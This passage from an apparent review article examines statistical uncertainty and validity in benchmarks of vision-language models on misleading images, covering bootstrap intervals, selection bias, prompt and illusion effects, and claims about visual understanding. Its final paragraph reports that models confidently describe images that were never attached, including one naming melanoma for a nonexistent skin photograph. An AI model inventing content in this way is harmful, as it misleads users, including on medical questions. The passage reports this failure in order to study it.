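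Wang offers a rule of thumb for cases where only accuracies are available. On many language-model benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of them and N the number of questions. With about 100 images and an accuracy of 70%, a difference has to reach about 9 percentage points to be significant. With all 624 images, about 4 points are enough.

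### Comparing two losses

The bootstrap can test whether two models differ in MVI-Sensitivity. McNemar's test can't, because each score combines two accuracies. Each bootstrap repetition draws 104 pairs at random from the original 104, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models' scores on the drawn pairs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models probably differ.

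Each bootstrap draw has to keep both models' answers to both images together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but a difference between two ratios is more complicated. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against using them with fewer than 100 items. MVI-Bench's categories have 100–107 pairs each, which is at or just above that limit.

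The bootstrap requires each model's individual answers, but the published accuracies are enough for a rougher calculation that treats the two models' results as independent. By that calculation, GPT-5 Chat kept 5% more of its accuracy on mirrors than GPT-4.1 did, with an interval from 12% less to 26% more. Even if comparing the models question by question halved the standard error, the interval would still include the possibility of no difference.

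The overall ranking is more reliable, at least at its extremes. Again with about 4% of pairs in c, the intervals are 16–25% for GPT-4.1, 19–27% for GPT-5 Chat and 43–54% for Molmo-7B. Molmo clearly lost a larger share of its accuracy than either GPT model, but the two GPT intervals overlap too much to show which of those models is less sensitive. In the middle of the ranking, seven models from InternVL3-8B (40.0%) to Qwen2.5-VL-3B (45.0%) are too close to put in order with this method.

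Eighteen models also allow 153 pairwise comparisons. If none of the models differed, about eight comparisons would still come out significant at the 5% level. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons and grouping statistically tied models into bands instead of ranking each one separately. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, is stricter than necessary when all the models answer the same questions.

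### Related images and repeated answers

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and accounting for the grouping tripled those errors. VisualFLIP has the same structure, since 515 of its pairs come from 13 templates, and VI-Probe shows variations of 27 illusions. A model that misreads one version of a template will probably misread others, so these benchmarks provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

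A bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole groups instead of single pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by grouping paraphrases of the same question. It also cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small.

The models' own variability adds to the uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang found that this "prediction noise" is usually larger than the data noise when models answer the same questions. Averaging several answers per question can therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty. On a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant with separate error bars,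 8 with paired comparison, and 2–4 with both pairing and averaging.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the proprietary models, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise pick the right option 55% of the time gets full marks for the question, and one that would pick it 45% of the time may get none. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the change to temperature zero triples the part of the variance that averaging repeated answers can't remove.

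### When models in the ranking help choose the questions

A larger set of pairs reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a biased choice of pairs. Chen and colleagues used InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to filter the pairs in MVI-Bench, dropping about 165 for which both models had answered correctly on both images. As calculated earlier, restoring these pairs would lower MVI-Sensitivity from 47.7% to about 35% for InternVL3-2B and from 45.0% to 33% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

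Removing the 165 pairs put the two filter models at a disadvantage, because they had answered all of them correctly. Another model may have failed on some of the pairs and so benefited from their removal. The last column below assumes that every model would have answered all 165 correctly, which is true of the two filter models but may overstate the scores of the others.

| Model | Published score | With 165 correct pairs added |
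|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (filter model) | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (filter model) | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 30.9% |

Even on this generous assumption, LLaVA-OneVision-7B falls behind InternVL3-2B, though by much less than the sampling error. Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-3B would disappear if Claude had missed the misleading image in 15 of the 165 pairs. The two filter models therefore rank low partly because of the selection. The selection may also lower the ranks of larger models in the same families, though to a lesser extent, if models from one family tend to solve the same pairs.

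Filtering could also affect comparisons between categories. If most of the removed pairs showed pictures of objects and few showed mirrors, the gap between those categories would be smaller than in the original set. Filtering with models that aren't in the ranking would make the comparison between ranked models fairer, and reporting scores on the unfiltered set would show how much filtering changes the results.

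### Option order, prompts and reasoning

Two teams can test the same model on the same images and get different scores. In MVI-Bench, the random order of the answer options could cause some of the difference. Teams could remove most of this effect by asking each question four times, with the right answer in each position once, and using the same orders for both images of a pair.

A model's reasoning setting can change its rank by several places. Chen and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash eighth of 18 by accuracy on misleading images when it answered directly. With reasoning, it would rank second if the other models' results stayed the same. A ranking that mixes the two settings therefore reflects which setting the testers chose for each model as well as differences between the models.

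The wording of the misleading cue also affects how often models change their answers. Mohammad and Younis pasted text onto images to deny that a visible object was there, using four versions that differed in wording and design. A bare label such as "dog: absent" misled most models less than a full sentence did. For six models, a new sentence held back for the final test changed answers 1.6–2.3 times as often as predicted from one of the earlier versions. Mohammad and Younis therefore average over all four versions to measure how much a model relies on text.

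### Adding up reliance and exposure

Even a precise score describes only the images in the test. Someone choosing a model wants to know how it will do on other images, where misleading cues may be more or less common. Shift-Reliance Alignment, which Mohammad and Younis introduced in October 2026, tries to predict this without running the models on the new images. It covers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present:

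Predicted error = source error + sum over all cues of (reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads)

The source error is a model's error rate on 200 labelled questions without misleading cues. Reliance is the extra error that a misleading edit causes compared with its matched control, measured here on 100 images. The last term, called the shift, depends on the new images and not on the model. A common cue doesn't count towards the shift if it agrees with the right answer.

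In an invented example with a single cue, Model V is predicted to have a source error of 5% and a reliance of 30 percentage points, and Model W a source error of 9% and a reliance of 10 percentage points.

| Questions on which the cue misleads | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 14% |
| 80% | 29% | 17% |

V is the better choice if the cue misleads on fewer than 20% of the questions, and W is better if it misleads on more. Any ranking that ignores how common the cue is will be wrong either below 20% or above it.

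A separate program estimates the shift, for instance by reading text in the images or by looking for objects that usually appear together. Such programs make mistakes, so the researchers measure their error rates on 650–1,200 labelled questions and correct for them:

Corrected share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a program flags 40% of the questions, detects 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the corrected share of misleading questions is (40 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 43%.

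### Does reliance carry over to other images?

The evidence is best for text, but the correlation of 0.93 between reliance and failures in the sticker test described earlier comes from only nine models. Its 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.00, and six of the nine models share an architecture, so the nine are not independent. Still, the researchers fixed their predictions before testing any of these models on sticker photographs.

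Reliance on scene context also predicted errors on ordinary photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled images. Across 18 models, it correlated at 0.78 with how often they reported objects that the scene suggested but that were absent. These were the models used to develop the score, so this is weaker evidence.

A model that relies heavily on one kind of cue doesn't necessarily rely heavily on another. Across the same 18 models, reliance on text that denied an object had a correlation of −0.34 with reliance on scene context. The interval, −0.76 to 0.20, includes zero but rules out a strong positive correlation. Models can rank differently even on two kinds of text. Reliance on sentences that denied an object had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of stickers that named a different object.

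The answer format also matters. Models' reliance measured with yes-or-no questions on COCO images did not predict their reliance when they had to name the object in a sticker photograph in their own words (a correlation of −0.02).

Predicting how much a cue will harm each model also doesn't necessarily identify the best one. On the sticker photographs, the score ranked InternVL3-14B first, but it got 16.3% of the questions wrong, while Qwen3-VL-8B got only 11.5% wrong. The reliance term was informative, but the source error, measured on other images, didn't predict errors even on the versions without stickers.

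### Predictions fixed in advance

The strongest test of the method used new photographs from two other collections, OpenImages and Objects365. Mohammad and Younis fixed the score, the 21 candidate models and their predictions before downloading the photographs. They built eight sets of 200 questions. In 80% of the questions, the object asked about was absent but at least two things that often appear with it were present.

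Selection by source error alone would have led to InternVL3-14B every time. Shift-Reliance Alignment selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B every time, which reduced the selected model's error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% (the interval for the reduction is 9.7–13.6 percentage points). The estimates of the share of misleading questions were rough, ranging from 41% to 82% when the true share was 80%, but they were accurate enough to lead to the better choice.

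That is a large improvement, but all eight sets tested the same choice between two models. A much simpler rule, choosing the model that least often reports absent objects on the hardest part of POPE, would also have picked Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The more complicated method did better across a wider range of 78 test sets, most of which the researchers had used earlier. On average, the model it chose had an error rate 2.2 points above the best model's, compared with 4.4 for the simple rule.

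The researchers expected the same switch to reduce errors on six new COCO sets, but the two models had nearly equal error rates, 6.4% and 6.6%. The researchers had also hoped to show that the new choice was at most one percentage point worse, but the data couldn't establish that.

The score predicted an average error of 35% on the new COCO images, but the actual figure was 8%. The researchers' explanation, worked out afterwards, is that COCO's supposedly misleading questions are easy. All 21 models answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35–41% on Objects365. Counting misleading questions is therefore not enough to predict error, because the same kind of cue can be much stronger in one collection than in another. COCO may be easier because the models saw its images in training, but the researchers did not test this.

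Anyone with several hundred labelled questions from the new images may not need the method. With 650 labels, testing the candidates directly worked about as well on OpenImages and Objects365. On COCO, direct testing did better than the method with 100 or more labels. Shift-Reliance Alignment also needs those 650 labels, but it can reuse them for other sets of questions from the same collection.

### Changing how often a cue misleads

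CueDial, a benchmark from the same paper, can be used to test any method of choosing a model at different levels of exposure. It has more than 32,000 yes-or-no questions with the recorded answers of 40 models. The share of misleading questions in a test set can range from 0% to 50%. Half the right answers are always "yes", so a model that habitually says "yes" can't gain or lose from a change in the balance of answers.

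The results cover eight combinations of cue and image collection, with 30 candidate models. Regret is the error rate of the model a method chooses minus that of the best model. When pasted text denied a visible object, methods that choose the most confident model had a regret of more than 40 percentage points at the worst level of exposure. Choosing by source error gave a regret of 17–26 points, and Shift-Reliance Alignment gave less than 3.

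With stickers, Shift-Reliance Alignment made the same choices as source error. With misleading scenes from COCO, its regret was 5.6 points, compared with 2.2 for source error. Its worst case over the eight combinations was similar to that of a method that runs every candidate on the new images, so its main advantage is that it doesn't require those runs.

### One ranking or several

A single ranking of models by sensitivity only partly reflects how they rank in each category of MVI-Bench. Across the 18 models, the MVI-Sensitivity rankings for any two of the six categories have an average correlation of about 0.5. The correlation is highest between mirrors and materials, at 0.72. Between pictures of objects and occlusion it is only 0.07, so a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Each category has about 100 pairs, so sampling error lowers all these correlations, and the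 true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

All 15 correlations are positive, so the models differ somewhat in general sensitivity. An overall score can separate GPT-4.1 from Molmo-7B, which did worse in five of the six categories. It is much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores, because the six categories have nearly equal numbers of pairs and few real uses will have that mix. Gemini 2.5 Flash got four more of the 105 misleading occlusion images right than GPT-5 Chat, which is too few to matter. On the 104 misleading mirror images, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35 fewer right than GPT-5 Chat. That difference should count for more than the overall ranking when choosing between them for a robot in a building full of mirrors.

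## What the scores show about visual understanding

Researchers often present benchmarks of misleading images as tests of whether a model understands what it sees. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, do this with ContraSense, a set of 4,698 items about generated scenes that defy common sense, such as a cat larger than a house. The argument from a sensitivity score to understanding has three steps:

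1. A model that understands an image bases its answer on the relevant evidence in it.
2. A misleading cue exposes answers that have some other basis.
3. Low sensitivity therefore indicates understanding, and high sensitivity indicates its absence.

Even if the first two statements are true, low sensitivity doesn't prove understanding, because the cues may fail to change a model's answers for some other reason. A defender of the argument can reply that understanding is still the best explanation once a test has made luck, memory and shortcuts unlikely. The argument therefore depends largely on how well the test rules these out.

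### Evidence and expectation

People who understand a picture use what they already know as well as what they see. If a sofa hides one of a dog's legs, the right answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" is four, although only three are visible. A model that gives the familiar answer is therefore not always making a mistake.

Expectations should give way to clear evidence, and the altered parts in CounterCount are fully visible. People almost always counted them correctly. A model might still reasonably discount a photograph of a rabbit with four ears, so Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what was visible. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%, which suggests that discounting strange pictures explains few of the errors.

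### Answering without the image

A model that ignores the images can have an MVI-Sensitivity of zero, as in the earlier examples of guessing. Removing the images and counting how many answers are still right would help detect this, but Chen and colleagues don't report that test for MVI-Bench.

Lin and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on five-option questions, with the images replaced by noise. The models still averaged more than 95% on common-sense questions about ordinary scenes, but they did much worse when asked what was odd about the counterintuitive scenes. Part of that gap may come from how the team made the questions. Experts removed ContraSense questions that gave away their own answers, but the paper doesn't clearly state whether the ordinary questions went through the same check.

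Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three newer models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models when they were shown the images.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, remaining questions | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
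| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 67.1% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 41.1% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 15.4% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

A model that always repeated its no-image answer would score 0% on the questions left after filtering, so the MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that both models use the images. On MicroVQA, whose questions have five options, the models did about as well as guessing. They may still have used the microscope images, because the filter keeps the hardest questions and those whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

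It is possible to write questions that require the image, as the very low no-image scores in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* show.

A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, because it may be able to get the answer from either the text or the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares answers with and without the image only as a proxy for whether the model ignores it, and tests whether the model's internal states carry the same signal.

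Removing only part of the image gives even weaker evidence. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, the test of whether an object is in a photograph, when three quarters of the image tokens were randomly deleted. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt that such scores reflect visual evidence. But the remaining tokens are spread across the picture, and the vision encoder has already mixed information between neighbouring squares, so they may be enough to show whether the object is there.

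### The book and the receipt

A model can also use the image and still be right by accident. This happened in some of the roughly 4% of MVI-Bench cases that models got right only on the misleading image. Chen and colleagues investigated such cases by finding the parts of the image that mattered most to the answer and covering them.

To find these parts, they measured the attention from the first token of the answer to each part of the image, then divided it by the attention that part received when the model was asked only for a general description of the image. A high ratio means the part became more important because of the question.

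Covering the receipt showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had counted it as a book. The model's answer changed, which shouldn't have happened if it had counted only the two real books.

The model counted the overlapping books as one book and the receipt as another. These errors cancelled out, so a program that checks only the final answer would mark the answer to the misleading image correct. The explanation is convincing, but the paper doesn't report what happened when the researchers covered an equally large patch of background, so the answer might have changed simply because part of the image was covered.

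The 4% figure is not an estimate of how often models are right by accident. It leaves out accidents in pairs where the model also got the normal image right, and it may include answers that changed because the options were in a different order. Cases where a model gets only the misleading image right still matter for a weak model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It got 46% of the misleading images right, so if the 4% applies to it, it got the easier, normal image wrong in about one in eleven of those pairs.

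Editing an image again can show that a model's correct answer was accidental, without examining the model's internals. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that answered correctly even though its written reasoning contained counting errors. When they changed the image so that a different answer was correct, the model repeated its original answer.

### Misled models that see part of the picture

A model with high sensitivity can still understand some of what an image shows. A model that counts a cup and its reflection as two cups has recognised a cup in both places. A large loss on pairs with the same right answer is also evidence that the images affect the model's answers.

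A model can understand some aspects of a picture and not others. It may recognise cups, for example, without understanding a scene with a mirror. A high score on mirror images therefore indicates a problem with reflections, not a general lack of understanding.

The same wrong answer can also have several causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Possible cause of the error | Added test | Result that supports this cause |
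|---|---|---|
| The model registers the change but favours the familiar answer | Make an equally visible change to an object with no familiar version | Most of the errors disappear |
| The detail is too small or hard to count | Enlarge the whole image, without cropping it | The model answers correctly |
| The model misreads the question | Ask separately what the picture shows and what is usual | The model answers both questions correctly |

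MVI-Sensitivity can't be used to distinguish these causes because it counts every lost correct answer the same way. More than one cause can also contribute.

There is good evidence that models are biased towards familiar answers. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name of the subject in each question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". This barely changed the results, so the models must have recognised the subject in the picture and recalled its usual count. Their attention to the parts they had to count was also weaker when they gave the familiar answer, and strengthening it reduced the bias.

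Training can recover some of the missed information. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on edited pictures, then replaced layers of the original language model with the trained ones. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to as much as 65.2%, although replacing only the middle layers raised it to 24.3%. This suggests that the original model already received much of the visual information it needed. But the training pictures were of the same kind as the test pictures, so the model may have learned to report an extra leg by default as well as to detect one.

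Counting difficulty also affects the scores. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on the ordinary images, where a model can recall the right number without counting. Recall can therefore hide weak counting on ordinary images, so the weakness shows up as sensitivity to the edit.

Letting a model compare the two images directly makes a change easier to notice. Sun and colleagues sorted answers into "correct", "familiar" and "other", and found that seven of eight models became more accurate when shown both images together. The gains varied widely and familiar answers remained common, so failing to notice the change is only part of the problem.

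Misreading the question is the easiest explanation to rule out. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks both what colour the object is "here" and what colour it is "usually". The study analyses only the pictures for which a model answers the first question with the visible colour and the second with the usual one. On those pictures, at least, the model has access to both colours and can choose between them. Misreading also seems a poor explanation for the leg-counting errors, since telling Qwen2.5-VL-3B to count the legs hardly helped.

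### Which answer to an illusion is right?

Optical illusions are a harder case because people are fooled too. The equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the answer "the top one is longer" is physically wrong but matches what people see. This is less of a problem in MVI-Bench, where people got 98% of the misleading illusion images right within five seconds.

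Ullman (2024) argues in *The Illusion-Illusion* that answers to such pictures can't simply be scored as accurate or inaccurate. He gave a model credit for a human-like response, either the illusory answer or a remark that the lines only seem unequal. A model that isn't fooled at all would be less human-like but, as Ullman notes, perhaps more objective.

The choice between the two standards should depend on the question. Someone who wants a measurement needs the physical fact, while a designer may want to know how a drawing will look to people. If the question is only which line "is" longer, the answer should be scored by the physical fact.

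Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, shows that the wording of a prompt can make the same model seem immune to an illusion or thoroughly fooled by it. He tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. When he asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and Haiku 3–13%, depending on whether it could reason first. When he told them the true answer and asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer 71–89% of the time.

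Some of those illusory answers came from the wording, since "Even so, which line looks longer?" prompts the model to pick a side. Watanabe also reversed the misleading patterns, so that a habit of answering "top" would match the illusion only half the time. When the prompt included the truth, Sonnet with reasoning picked the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side, so the pattern in the drawing clearly affected its choice. But as Watanabe points out, the model may have learned how people describe such patterns instead of seeing them as people do.

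### What a memorised right answer is worth

Judging answers by the physical facts has a weakness, because a model can have learned from books that the lines in a famous illusion are equal. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested for this with fake illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the fake version, the circle that looks larger is actually larger. They asked models about both the actual and the apparent sizes.

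| Both questions right | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 60.7% | 0% |

For the models, the last column includes only fake versions of illusions on which they had answered both questions correctly. GPT-4o did better than people on the genuine illusions, but on most of the fake ones it said the unequal shapes were equal. VI-Probe found the same pattern in GPT-5 with inverted illusions.

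Memory may not explain all of these errors. Claude 3.5 still got both questions right in only 11.8% of cases when the researchers removed the illusion-causing patterns from the fake versions. It may have been poor at seeing the differences or inclined to judge things equal.

The newer models Watanabe tested had no such difficulty with plain drawings. Without the misleading patterns, Sonnet detected real differences of 10% in 99–100% of cases. But in every drawing with a misleading pattern, the lines, sizes or shades to be compared were equal. A model that had only learned that such things are "really the same" would pass, so the results don't rule out recall. Drawings with both a misleading pattern and a real difference would test for recall.

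Some of the models' answers clearly came from recognising the figure. For example, the models reported movement in nearly all the control versions of the Ouchi pattern, although these lack the feature that makes the original seem to move.

A memorised answer is poor evidence that the model has compared the two lines in the image, although it is still knowledge and helps someone who wants the illusion explained. People who know an illusion may also answer from memory at first glance, but Ullman argues that they would notice on closer inspection that the lines differ.

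### Can behaviour establish understanding?

On one view, understanding is just the ability to do tasks that require it. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), language research has mostly taken this behavioural approach, testing systems on tasks that people believe require understanding. For images, this means that a model understands a picture if, across a wide range of questions and edits, its answers change when the relevant things change and stay the same otherwise. People judge whether someone else has understood a picture in roughly the same way.

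The usual objection to the behavioural view is that a system could give all the right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by storing the answer to every question in the benchmark. Defenders can reply that new pictures would expose such a system. The text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays is an apparent example of the problem, and a simple behavioural test, changing the X-ray, would have revealed that it couldn't see. Still, any real test is finite and may miss a shortcut nobody thought of.

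Others therefore want evidence from inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between what a system does, what information its internal states contain, and whether the system uses that information. Evidence of use is the strongest of the three, but the book describes it as scarce. Zhou and colleagues provide some for images. They traced the sudden effect of replacing the hidden state at layer 27 to that layer's attention step, which they could not have located by counting right and wrong answers.

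Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about the inner workings of language models make it hard to dismiss them as mere imitators, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They also find that models, unlike people, use several different mechanisms in parallel, and they prefer to ask what kinds of understanding a model has rather than whether it understands.

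Researchers show that an internal state matters by changing it and observing the model's answer, much as they do with images. Tests with edited images can rule out particular shortcuts, such as ignoring the image or always giving the familiar answer, but they can't rule out every shortcut. They can support a limited claim, for example that a model's leg counts depend on the visible legs across many kinds of animal. Internal evidence can strengthen that claim, but neither kind of evidence yet justifies the general claim that a model understands images.

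### Finding failures

Using the scores to find failures requires no theory of understanding. If a model loses most of its accuracy when a mirror is present, that is a reason to test it carefully before using it around mirrors, whatever the cause. The warning still depends on having enough pairs, suitable controls and images like those the model will be used on. The cause matters when someone tries to fix the problem, since sharper images may help a model that can't detect the legs but not one that detects them and still answers "four".

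A model with a low sensitivity score can also have a serious failure that the score doesn't measure. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 to answer 200 questions about images, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photograph that didn't exist, melanoma was among its common answers. MVI-Sensitivity can't detect this behaviour because every question in MVI-Bench comes with an image.
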